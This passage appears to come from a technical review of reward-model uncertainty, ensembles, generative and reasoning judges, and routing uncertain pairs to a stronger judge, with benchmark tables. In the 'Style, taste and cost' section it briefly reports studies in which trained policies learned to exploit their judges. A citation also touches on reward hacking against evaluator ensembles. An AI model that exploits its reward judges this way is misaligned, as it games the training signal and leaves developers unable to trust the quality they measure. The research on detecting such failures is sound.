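The intervals also depend on a multiplier, which was 2 for the ensemble of heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A larger multiplier widens the intervals and lowers both confident rates. The test used only one cut-off for each estimator, and the estimators' order might change at another. AUROC would avoid this problem because it covers all cut-offs.

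### PURM on unfamiliar subjects

PURM's average uncertainty was higher on five datasets covering unfamiliar subjects or languages than on RewardBench's chat pairs. Sun and colleagues ran the same test on an ensemble of five reward models and on a model with several reward heads. For each of these, uncertainty was roughly the same across all six datasets.

These averages come from comparing responses within each dataset. Because PURM bases its uncertainty on the overlap between reward distributions, a dataset gets a high average if its responses all have similar rewards. A set of uniformly good legal answers could therefore have a higher average than a mix of good and bad chat responses, even if PURM's training data covered both subjects equally well.

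The test also compares whole datasets, so it can't show whether PURM's uncertainty is higher for the pairs it misranks. An estimate could separate chat pairs from Japanese pairs perfectly and still have an AUROC of 0.5 for identifying misranked pairs within each dataset.

### Errors with low uncertainty

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every member of an ensemble makes. Suppose all five members have learned to score confident wording higher, a bias that Fein and colleagues found in leading reward models. If we subtract each member's reward for a confident wrong answer from its reward for a hedged correct one, the differences might be −1.1, −0.9, −1.0, −1.2 and −0.8. Every member misranks the pair, but the standard deviation is only 0.16.

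The mathematics of this limit appears in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Let each of J reward models have an error with variance σ², and let ρ now be the average correlation between their errors. If the models' scores have the same scale and zero point, then

variance of the average score's error = σ²[1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ]

expected disagreement = σ²(1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ)

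The two always add up to σ², so as the models share more of their error, disagreement falls and the average becomes less reliable. The table shows this for four models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

No method that uses only these scores can detect an error that all four models share. If all four score one response 2 points above another, the first may be 2 points better, or the two may be equally good and all four models may overrate the first by 2 points. The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can distinguish them.

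Afrin and Shihab measured the errors of real reward models and found that an ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. However, they had to use another reward model as the standard of quality, and any noise in that standard looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors.

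Sun and colleagues' results contain more direct evidence. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, PURM's accuracy was 50.2%, no better than guessing. Its average loss, −ln of the probability given to the chosen response, was 1.02. A model that gave both responses in every pair a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. PURM's loss was about the same as that of a model that gave 85% probability to the response it ranked higher in every pair and was right half the time.

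Averaging five ordinary reward models barely reduced the loss, from 1.04 for a single model to 1.03. If the models' confident errors had been independent, averaging would have cancelled many of them and brought the loss much closer to 0.69.

Distance from the training data fails in a different way, because a pair can closely resemble the training pairs and still contain an error that the model never learned to detect. For example, a school physics question in ordinary prose is familiar even if one answer contains a wrong term. The SNGP model misranked 55% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. When Xu and colleagues replaced its verdicts on the most uncertain 2% of the benchmark with those of a stronger judge, accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 0.6 points. Replacing a random 2% raised it by 0.7 points. Both gains are small, and uncertainty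 did beat random choice when they replaced more verdicts, but the highest uncertainties were evidently not concentrated on these errors.

The AUROC estimates for SNGP give a rough idea of how common confident errors are. If uncertainty is normally distributed with equal variance for correct and incorrect rankings, about 28% of the misranked pairs on RewardBench and about 37% on RM-Bench are in the half of the benchmark with lower uncertainty.

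Recent work on other kinds of models suggests that shared errors are widespread, but that disagreement can still be useful. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users' answers and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was shared by all the simulators. Disagreement between simulators still identified bad estimates of differences with an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC was 0.16 lower for absolute levels, which parallels the advantage of measuring uncertainty in reward differences instead of single rewards.

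Models from different developers can also be confident in the same wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude sometimes chose the same wrong answer to hard science questions, and each model usually repeated its answer when asked again. There were only 12 such questions, so the overlap could be due to chance.

Disagreement may also stop predicting error as the data becomes less familiar. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested an ensemble of five models that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations like the training data and 0.03 when the actions were random. Nobody has shown the same drop in reward models, but the possibility is a reason to measure AUROC on unfamiliar pairs as well as held-out familiar ones.

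To find confident errors, developers need to label pairs that the uncertainty estimate marks as safe. If they label 300 such pairs drawn at random and find no errors, the error rate among all pairs marked safe is probably below 1%. The sample should come from the responses that the reward model will score, supplemented by pairs in which style favours the wrong answer. A formal guarantee requires far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on the error that remains after averaging an ensemble, but with 80 maths prompts it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

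## Using a generative or reasoning judge instead

When every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, only a different source of evidence can reveal it. A generative judge could provide that evidence because it can solve a maths problem or count words before writing its verdict. This takes far more compute, so developers need to know which pairs a judge ranks more accurately, and why.

### From a written verdict to a probability

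Developers typically instruct a judge to output "A" if the first response is better and "B" if the second is. To get a graded preference like that of a pairwise reward model, they can read the probability of each token instead of sampling one.

Many judges favour one position, so developers usually ask twice, with the responses swapped the second time. Wang and colleagues average the two probabilities that y₁ wins:

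P(y₁ preferred) = ½ [π("A" | y₁ first) + π("B" | y₂ first)]

If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.8 regardless of the responses, the two terms are 0.8 and 0.2, which average to 0.5. A pure preference for the first position therefore cancels out.

The final token's probability is less informative for a reasoning judge, because the verdict is nearly certain once the judge has written a long argument for one response. Most of the uncertainty is in which argument it writes. Developers can estimate the probability that the judge prefers a response by sampling several judgments and counting the verdicts. With only one judgment for each order of the two responses, they get a win, a loss or a disagreement, which they can treat as a tie.

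A judge that compares pairs can also evaluate larger groups of responses. It can find the best of n responses in n − 1 comparisons by comparing each winner with the next response. Alternatively, it can compare every response with one shared reference response and score each response by its probability of winning.

### GRAM: learning from pairs without labels

GRAM, the generative reward model of Wang and colleagues, answers with a single token and doesn't reason first. It learns in two stages. In the first, the model reads a prompt and learns to write two responses to it, one after the other:

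loss = −ln π(y₁, y₂ | x)

The first stage needs no preference labels and is meant to teach the model how responses to the same prompt can differ. In the second stage, the model learns from preference pairs to predict the labels "A" and "B".

The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 1 − ε certain. Let z be the model's raw score for the correct label minus its raw score for the other. If only these two tokens are possible, the probability of the correct label is σ(z), and the loss is

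loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(z) − ε ln σ(−z)

Since σ(−z) = e^(−z) σ(z), the last logarithm equals ln σ(z) − z. Substituting this gives

loss = −ln σ(z) + εz

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with z in place of the difference between two rewards. The second term penalises large values of z. The total is lowest when σ(z) = 1 − ε, so with GRAM's ε of 0.1, training pushes z towards ln 9, or about 2.2, instead of increasing it indefinitely.

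The model computes both raw scores after reading the whole pair, so they are not separate rewards for the two responses. The formula therefore matches the loss of a pairwise reward model. An explicit model trained with label smoothing has the same loss, so the loss can't be why a generative model generalises differently.

Wang and colleagues trained explicit and generative models on the same 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The explicit and generative rows in the table are for plain versions of these models, trained without GRAM's first stage or label smoothing.

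| Base model | Reward model | Familiar pairs (%) | RewardBench (%) | HHH-Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Explicit | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Explicit | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

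The plain explicit models scored 2.5 and 3 points higher than the plain generative models on familiar pairs, but about 6 points lower on RewardBench. The familiar test had only 1,000 pairs, so its gaps are less certain, although the explicit model scored higher with both base models.

GRAM's first stage raised scores more than the smoothing did. Leaving it out lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while leaving out the smoothing lowered the smaller model's score by 1.5. The first stage also reduced the need for labels in a new domain. With 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries, a model without it scored 56.5% on summarisation and GRAM scored 71.6%. When Wang and colleagues removed all summaries from the first stage, GRAM still scored 67.4%.

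Wang and colleagues suggest that generative training generalises better because it is harder, with more varied inputs. But their generative models also read both responses together, while the explicit ones scored each response alone, and that could explain the gap too. Two earlier results support this second explanation. Razin and colleagues tested a generative model that scored one response at a time, and it did no better than an explicit model on reworded pairs. Xu and colleagues' ordinary pairwise model has an explicit head but reads both responses, and it reached 87.7% on RewardBench with the 8-billion-parameter Llama and under 7,000 training pairs. Its training data was different, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

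### Training a judge to reason

Preference labels record which response is better but not why, so developers can't train a judge to imitate good reasoning from labels alone. With reinforcement learning, they can instead reward the judge when its verdict matches the label, which reinforces the reasoning that led to that verdict.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judges with 7 to 32 billion parameters this way. They first fine-tuned ordinary Qwen models on about 8,700 judgments written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. The judge is instructed to sort each prompt into one of two types. For maths, code and similar tasks, it solves the problem and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes weighted criteria and applies them.

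The next training stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair, and each gets a reward of +1 if its verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO calculates each judgment's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight judgments are right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each correct judgment gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair, even if some of the reasoning was poor.

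Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, avoided human labels. For 17,000 chat prompts, they had a language model distort the prompt and answer the distorted version, which produced a worse response to the original. For 5,000 maths problems, they used solutions with wrong answers as the worse responses. One version of J1 is rewarded only if its verdict is right with the two responses shown in both orders.

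DeepSeek-GRM-27B had much more data. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned it on 1.27 million examples before reinforcement learning on 237,000.

Differences of two or three points between such judges may be due to chance. When Whitehouse and colleagues changed the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1, the smaller version of J1 fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench, a set of hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. But if every judgment contains a verdict, GRPO's usual scaling gives a wrong verdict the same advantage under either reward, so the change should not affect training.

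### How accurate reasoning judges have become

The reference point from 2025 is DeepSeek-R1, which scored its 78.9% on RM-Bench's hard comparisons without any training as a judge.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a Qwen3 judge with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. One version earned rewards for its verdicts alone, while the other also had to give reasons that matched those of human annotators. The table compares both versions with the largest RM-R1 and an explicit model on RM-Bench.

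| Model | Chat (%) | Maths (%) | Code (%) | Safety (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (explicit) | 71.8 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 94.3 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 judge, verdict reward | 68.7 | 95.9 | 81.3 | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen3 judge, verdict and reasons | 74.9 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 93.6 | 87.1 |

Maths and code account for over 90% of RM-R1's lead over the explicit model. On chat, where the wrong response usually contains a planted factual error, the judge trained on verdicts alone did worse than the explicit model. A judge can find a mistake in a derivation by reasoning through it, but reasoning doesn't help it catch a factual error if it never learned the relevant fact.

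*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an even higher score, 90.8%, for a judge built from a 26-billion-parameter model. A 235-billion-parameter judge scored 87.3%, and most of the difference came from the hard comparisons. The smaller judge also scored 88.3% on JudgeBench, where the best judge from Wang, Liu and colleagues scored 82.0%.

But scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wang, Liu and colleagues report 83.1% on RM-Bench for a public judge called RewardAnything-8B, while Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, report 71.7% for the same judge. Nearly all of the drop is in maths and code, which are each about 20 points lower. This might mean the second test allowed less reasoning.

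The ranking of judges also depends on the benchmarks. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a small judge that writes criteria for each task and uses tools to check them. Reasoning judges with 32 billion parameters beat it on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it averaged 69.1% over a wider set of benchmarks, compared with 65.8% for the best of those larger judges.

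### Is it the reasoning?

A reasoning judge usually differs from an explicit reward model in its base model and training data as well as in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues separated some of these differences by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to give only the verdict, without reasoning. The RMB benchmark covers 49 realistic kinds of task.

| Training | Reasons first? | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | RMB (%) | Average (%) |
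|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, verdicts only | No | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Written judgments, then verdicts only | No | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Written judgments, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| 9,000 pairs, verdicts only | No | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| 9,000 pairs, written judgments | Yes | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |

When trained on all the data, the reasoning judge scored 3.8 points higher on average than the verdict-only model. The gain was 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench. Some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than reasoning, since the verdict-only models had supervised training instead. When both models had supervised training on 9,000 pairs, the reasoning model still scored 2.6 points higher, but it had also learned from stronger models' explanations.

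Reasoning explains less than half of the advantage over explicit models on RM-Bench. The best explicit model in the same study, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 70.9%. The Qwen model that gave only verdicts scored 75.4%. That 4.5-point difference must come from the Qwen model's base model, its training data or its reading both responses together.

The base model has an effect of similar size. When Chen and colleagues started from a Qwen model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the RM-Bench score rose from 79.1% to 83.9%, but the RMB score fell from 73.0% to 69.8%. Whitehouse and colleagues found the same mixed pattern in Llama models that were trained on R1's reasoning but not as judges. Training on R1's reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score on RM-Bench from 54.0% to 69.3%, but lowered its accuracy on JudgeBench, where a verdict had to be right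 with the two responses in both orders, from 32.3% to 30.5%.

Turning reasoning off in an existing model is a more direct test. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the same models with thinking mode on and off, and reported higher accuracy with it on, even when the non-thinking versions had better prompts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) instead measured how consistent judges were when told to skip their explanations. On hard comparisons, weaker models became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

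Reasoning seems to help most when there is something to check. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) makes this visible because one part consists of human choices between chatbot answers and the other of answers with a known correct verdict. Whitehouse and colleagues give these results:

| Model | Human preference (%) | Correctness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (explicit) | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B (reasoning judge) | 64.7 | 59.8 |
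| Llama 3.3 70B, not trained as a judge | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| J1, trained from the same Llama | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0 | 76.5 |

J1's training added 7.2 points on correctness but only 0.4 on human preference. The explicit model predicted people's choices as well as DeepSeek-R1 did, with a small fraction of its parameters, but was 10 points behind on correctness. It also beat DeepSeek-GRM on both parts when both had the same number of preference pairs, so writing out reasons does not guarantee better rankings.

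### More data for an explicit model

Developers can also use their compute to train a better explicit reward model once, instead of having a judge reason about every pair. The main example is Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on about 26 million preference pairs, compared with about 80,000 for the first Skywork models.

Zhou and Li tested whether both generations' rankings follow the user's request. From the first generation to the second, with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama as the base, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.0% on pairs and from 42.1% to 46.6% at picking the best of four responses. The Qwen version of V2 matched a prompted language model almost 30 times its size when the larger model ranked all four responses at once. When the larger model graded each response separately, the Qwen version beat it by 12 points on pairs.

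Their benchmark contains no incorrect maths or code, so it leaves out the errors that reasoning is best at finding. The RM-Bench comparisons above may favour the judges, because they use a first-generation Skywork model. They don't show how much of the judges' lead would remain against an explicit model trained on 26 million pairs.

Extra data doesn't remove every bias either. In the earlier tests, a V2 model favoured confident wrong answers over hedged correct ones.

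### Verdicts that change with the order

Swapping the order of the two responses often changes even a trained judge's verdict. The table shows how well Whitehouse and colleagues' attempts to prevent this worked on JudgeBench. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so order can't affect it, but it may give both responses the same score.

| Judge | Right in both orders, or higher score for the right response (%) | Verdict changed, or scores tied (%) |
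|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, not trained as a judge | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| J1 8B, trained on both orders | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| J1 8B, rewarded only if right in both orders | 45.4 | 26.0 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | 57.7 | 8.0 |
| J1 70B, trained on both orders | 60.0 | 20.6 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | 60.0 | 16.6 |

This measure puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage because they must be correct in both orders. A fairer comparison averages their accuracy over the two orders and counts a pointwise tie as half correct. The smaller pointwise judge then scores 61.7% and the best smaller pairwise judge 58.5%, a gap of 3 points instead of 12. Among the larger judges, the pairwise version scores higher, at 70.8% against 68.3%.

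The same adjustment matters when developers want to know what a training method has improved. Sun, Bai and colleagues trained judges to prefer well-supported explanations, without showing them any swapped pairs. On HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, their Qwen judge's accuracy in the original order rose from 65.2% to 71.5%. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 53.6% to 62.9%, and the share on which it gave the same verdict in both orders rose from 67.9% to 81.4%.

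When the verdicts from the two orders disagree, exactly one is right, so average accuracy is the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share where the verdict changed. Average accuracy was 69.7% before training and 72.2% after, so a developer who already asks in both orders would gain about 2.5 points, not 6.3. The share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders also rose, from 14.3% to 18.5%. For the Llama judge, the average gain was larger, about 8 points.

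### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked whether judges' reasons match people's. They split annotators' explanations from HelpSteer3 into separate points and measured how many of those points a judge also found, matching each of the judge's reasons to at most one point.

In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotators preferred the second response, partly because the first was too long and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 found both faults. The smaller o3-mini also chose the second response, but because it had emojis and a heading, "Under 100 Characters", which o3-mini accepted as true.

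After training on verdicts alone, the share of the annotators' points that the Qwen3 judge found fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the reward also depended on matching the annotators' reasons, the judge found 37% of their points and became more accurate on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

A judge's explanation may also differ from what determined its verdict. Sun, Bai and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results, but they found that their judges' explanations usually changed when the researchers edited the relevant part of a response. This is better evidence that the explanations reflect what determined the verdicts than their plausibility alone.

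### Style, taste and cost

Judges may prefer writing that resembles their own. Most of these benchmark results can't reveal such a preference, because GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses in RM-Bench and both responses in the JudgeBench pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues used. A developer can test for it by pairing correct responses from the judge's model family with wrong ones from another family, then reversing the roles. If the judge is much more accurate when its own family is right, it favours writing like its own.

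Generative judges are also weak on matters of taste. In Zhou and Li's tests, creative writing was the hardest domain for generative models but not for explicit ones. The creative writing responses were also the longest, which may have made the intended differences in style harder to find. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning made a judge less accurate by bringing in irrelevant considerations. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies learned to exploit both reasoning and non-reasoning judges.

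Reasoning also takes time, because a judge generates its tokens one after another. J1's pairwise judgments are about 500 tokens long. Comparing every pair among eight responses in both orders takes 56 judgments, or about 28,000 generated tokens per prompt. A pointwise explicit reward model reads each response once and generates no tokens.

Cutting the reasoning short lowers accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that their judges improved as the token limit rose from 512 to 8,192. For the 26-billion-parameter judge, a limit of 4,096 tokens lowered the JudgeBench score from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some judgments ended before the verdict. Repeated sampling helps less, at least for J1, where taking the majority of 32 judgments raised the larger model's PPE score only from 69.6% to 70.4%.

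## Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A reasoning judge takes too much compute to rank every pair that reinforcement learning produces, and on many pairs it is no more accurate than a reward model, so routing sends the judge only some pairs. Sending a group of pairs raises accuracy on that group by the difference between the judge's accuracy and the reward model's. The pairs worth sending are therefore those on which the judge does much better, which aren't always the pairs that the reward model ranks worst. For example, if the reward model ranks 55% of a group correctly and the judge ranks 58% correctly, sending the group gains only three percentage points.

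### From a verdict to an advantage

Xu and colleagues built a router around their SNGP pairwise model, whose uncertainty reflects how far a pair lies from the training data. It handles each pair in three steps:

1. Score the pair in both orders. The reward difference is d = ½[p(x, y₁, y₂) − p(x, y₂, y₁)], and the uncertainty is the average of the two values of u.
2. If the uncertainty is at or below a threshold, keep d.
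3. Otherwise, ask the judge which response is better. Replace d with 2 if the judge picks y₁, −2 if it picks y₂, and 0 if it calls a tie.

A difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 88%, so the router treats a verdict as strong evidence but not as certain.

Policy-gradient training needs only these differences, because a response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other responses to the same prompt. One verdict from the judge can outweigh several of the reward model's scores. Suppose there are four responses, and the reward model puts A's differences from B, C and D at 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. A's advantage is then 0.2. If the router sends A and B to the judge, and the judge prefers A, the 0.3 becomes 2 and A's advantage rises to 0.77. B's advantage falls by the same 0.57.

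### Accuracy for a given number of calls

The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 6,766 pairs, and the judge was DeepSeek-R1. As a control, Xu and colleagues sent the judge the same number of pairs chosen at random. The table gives accuracy and running time for both kinds of routing.

| Benchmark | Pairs sent (%) | Accuracy, by uncertainty (%) | Accuracy, at random (%) | Time, by uncertainty (s) | Time, at random (s) |
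|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 518 | 518 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 1,113 | 1,093 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7 | 76.6 | 73.5 | 2,200 | 1,979 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 | 3,007 | 2,615 |
| RM-Bench | 100 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 5,642 | 5,642 |
| RewardBench | 0 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 107 | 107 |
| RewardBench | 9.2 | 89.2 | 87.5 | 245 | 208 |
| RewardBench | 24.1 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 540 | 361 |
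| RewardBench | 42.5 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 609 | 541 |
| RewardBench | 100 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 1,113 | 1,113 |

Sending pairs to the judge at random should raise accuracy in proportion to the share sent. On RM-Bench the judge is 20.1 points more accurate than the reward model, so sending 44.1% of pairs at random should raise accuracy by 8.9 points, to 76.9%, which is close to the observed 77.1%. Routing by uncertainty raised accuracy by 13.9 points with the same number of calls. That is a gain of about 31 points on the pairs sent, compared with 20 points across all pairs. These calculations are approximate because the benchmark score weights each domain equally, while the share of calls weights each pair equally.

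Repeating this calculation for each increase in calls shows when to stop. On RM-Bench, the gain per pair was about 33 points for the most uncertain 11% of pairs, 31 for the next 16%, 30 for the next 17% and 11 for the rest. On RewardBench, it was 21 points for the first 9%, then 9, 5 and finally 1 for the groups that followed. A small number of calls therefore gives most of the available improvement on RewardBench, but on RM-Bench the gain per pair stayed almost as high until 44% of pairs had been sent.

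The judge also takes longer on uncertain pairs, which reduces the advantage of uncertainty routing over random routing. Random routing took 2,615 seconds to reach 77.1% on RM-Bench. In the same time, uncertainty routing would have reached about 79%, based on linear interpolation between its two nearest results, so its lead is about 2 points instead of 4.8. On RewardBench, the lead at equal time is 1.5 points instead of 2.5.

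The running times also depend on the judge's host, which accepted at most 200 requests a minute. At that limit, judging all 2,985 RewardBench pairs takes at least 15 of the 18.6 minutes recorded. A higher limit would shorten the running time without changing how much compute the judge uses.

### Is it the uncertainty or the subject?

Maths and code account for 86% of the improvement on RM-Bench. The table compares the domains when the router sends 44.1% of all pairs.

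| Domain | Prompts | Reward model alone (%) | Random routing (%) | Uncertainty routing (%) | Judge alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 67.1 | 70.1 | 73.2 | 76.8 |
| Maths | 529 | 59.5 | 76.8 | 83.5 | 95.7 |
| Code | 228 | 54.2 | 69.9 | 78.3 | 87.8 |
| Safety | 441 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.0 |

A much simpler rule might do as well. Maths and code make up 57% of the prompts, so with the same number of calls, a developer could send a random 77% of the maths and code pairs to the stronger judge, and no chat or safety pairs. That would raise the maths score by about 28 points and the code score by about 26, for an overall score of about 81.5%, compared with 81.9% for uncertainty routing.

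The results suggest that uncertainty helped little within each domain. A router that chose pairs at random within each domain would have to send 63% of the chat pairs, 66% of the maths pairs and 72% of the code pairs to match the observed gains. Together these make up 45% of the benchmark, almost exactly the share that Xu and colleagues sent. Some of their calls must have gone to safety pairs, since accuracy there changed too, so uncertainty probably helped a little within domains. But most of its advantage over random routing could come from separating maths and code from safety. Xu and colleagues don't report the number of calls in each domain, which would settle the question.

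To route by subject, developers must first measure how much better the judge is in each subject. They often already have programs to check maths and code, which leaves mostly chat for the judge. On chat, uncertainty routing beat random routing by 3 points, but the test had only 129 prompts.

Selecting pairs by uncertainty didn't help on RewardBench's safety pairs. When 42.5% of all pairs were sent to the judge, random routing scored 91.6% on safety and uncertainty routing scored 90.0%. The judge alone scored 91.1% and the reward model alone 89.4%, so random routing should average about 90.1%. Random routing therefore beat its expected average by chance, but uncertainty routing did no better than that average.

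Xu and colleagues compared their router only with random selection. A developer could instead send the stronger judge the pairs with the smallest reward differences, which requires no extra training pass or covariance matrix. In theory this wastes calls on pairs that people disagree about, but nobody has shown that SNGP's uncertainty is the better routing signal for reward models.

### Training a policy with the router

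The main reason to build a router is to improve the reward during reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 prompts from UltraFeedback, with four responses to each, which gives six pairs per prompt and 116,736 in total. They presented each pair sent to the judge in only one order, so any position bias affected the rewards.

The table gives results on three tests of open-ended answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval report win rates against versions of GPT-4, and AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for answer length. For MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers from 1 to 10.

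| Reward during training | Pairs sent (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.5 | 22.31 | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 7.65 |
| Uncertainty routing | 6.6 | 28.9 | 26.28 | 7.65 |
| Random routing | 6.4 | 26.5 | 25.70 | 7.71 |
| Uncertainty routing | 9.0 | 28.9 | 26.34 | 7.63 |
| Random routing | 9.3 | 27.7 | 25.14 | 7.41 |
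| Uncertainty routing | 18.3 | 29.8 | 26.45 | 7.71 |
| Random routing | 17.5 | 28.5 | 25.98 | 7.45 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward model alone. At the highest call rate, uncertainty routing added 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 0.06 on MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, random routing with a third as many calls tied for the best average.

Uncertainty routing beat random routing in all six comparisons on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, by 0.5 to 2.4 points. But the Arena-Hard confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way and account only for variation in the evaluation. Xu and colleagues averaged three evaluations on AlpacaEval but report no repeated training runs. With random routing, adding the judge's verdicts on 6.4% of pairs lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 28.1% to 26.5%, although the judge is more accurate than the reward model. Chance in training or evaluation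 is more likely to have caused this drop than the verdicts, which suggests how much one run can vary.

### Setting the threshold from a budget

The threshold determines the number of calls, so a developer can choose it based on how many calls the judge can handle. Each training batch in this experiment had 256 prompts and 1,536 pairs. If the judge can answer 200 requests a minute and each batch can wait one minute, the budget is 200 calls, or 13% of the pairs, and the threshold is the 87th percentile of their uncertainties. In general, for a budget of B calls and N pairs, the threshold is the uncertainty below which a fraction 1 − B/N of the pairs fall.

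A threshold chosen on one dataset can send a very different share of pairs to the stronger judge on another. At a threshold of 1.30, the judge received 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs and 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs, but only 9.0% of the pairs in policy training. Xu and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 1.20 to send 18.3% of the training pairs.

The share of pairs sent to the judge can also drift during training, because the policy changes while the reward model's training data stays the same. With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the judge gets more calls if the policy's responses become less like that data and fewer if they become more like it. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to stay within the judge's request limit. The simplest way is to score the whole batch first and send the B most uncertain pairs.

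This keeps the number of judge calls constant, but not the quality of the rewards. Suppose 200 pairs per batch exceed the original threshold early in training and 600 do later. With a budget of 200 calls per batch, 400 of those 600 pairs would not go to the judge. Developers should therefore also track how many pairs exceed the original threshold, and raise the budget or retrain the reward model if the number keeps growing.

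*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), a formal analysis of such systems, notes that changing a threshold changes how difficult the remaining cases are at each stage. The judge may therefore be less accurate on the pairs it receives than on its benchmark overall, and developers need to measure its accuracy on those pairs again when they move the threshold.

### Setting the threshold from an accuracy target

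Developers can instead decide how much accuracy they are willing to lose compared with sending every pair to the strong judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text. When JEV's confidence falls below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgment.

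They choose the threshold on labelled pairs from the intended task. For each pair, let cᵢ be 1 if the combined system is right and GPT-6 wrong, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The obvious rule is to take the threshold with the fewest calls for which the average c̄ is at least −0.02, a loss of two points. A more cautious rule allows for sampling error:

c̄ − 1.645 · s/√n ≥ −0.02

where s is the standard deviation of the cᵢ and n is the number of labelled pairs. In one test with 100 pairs, a threshold of 0.9 lost exactly two points and passed the simple rule. The cautious rule put the possible loss at 4.3 points and chose 0.95 instead.

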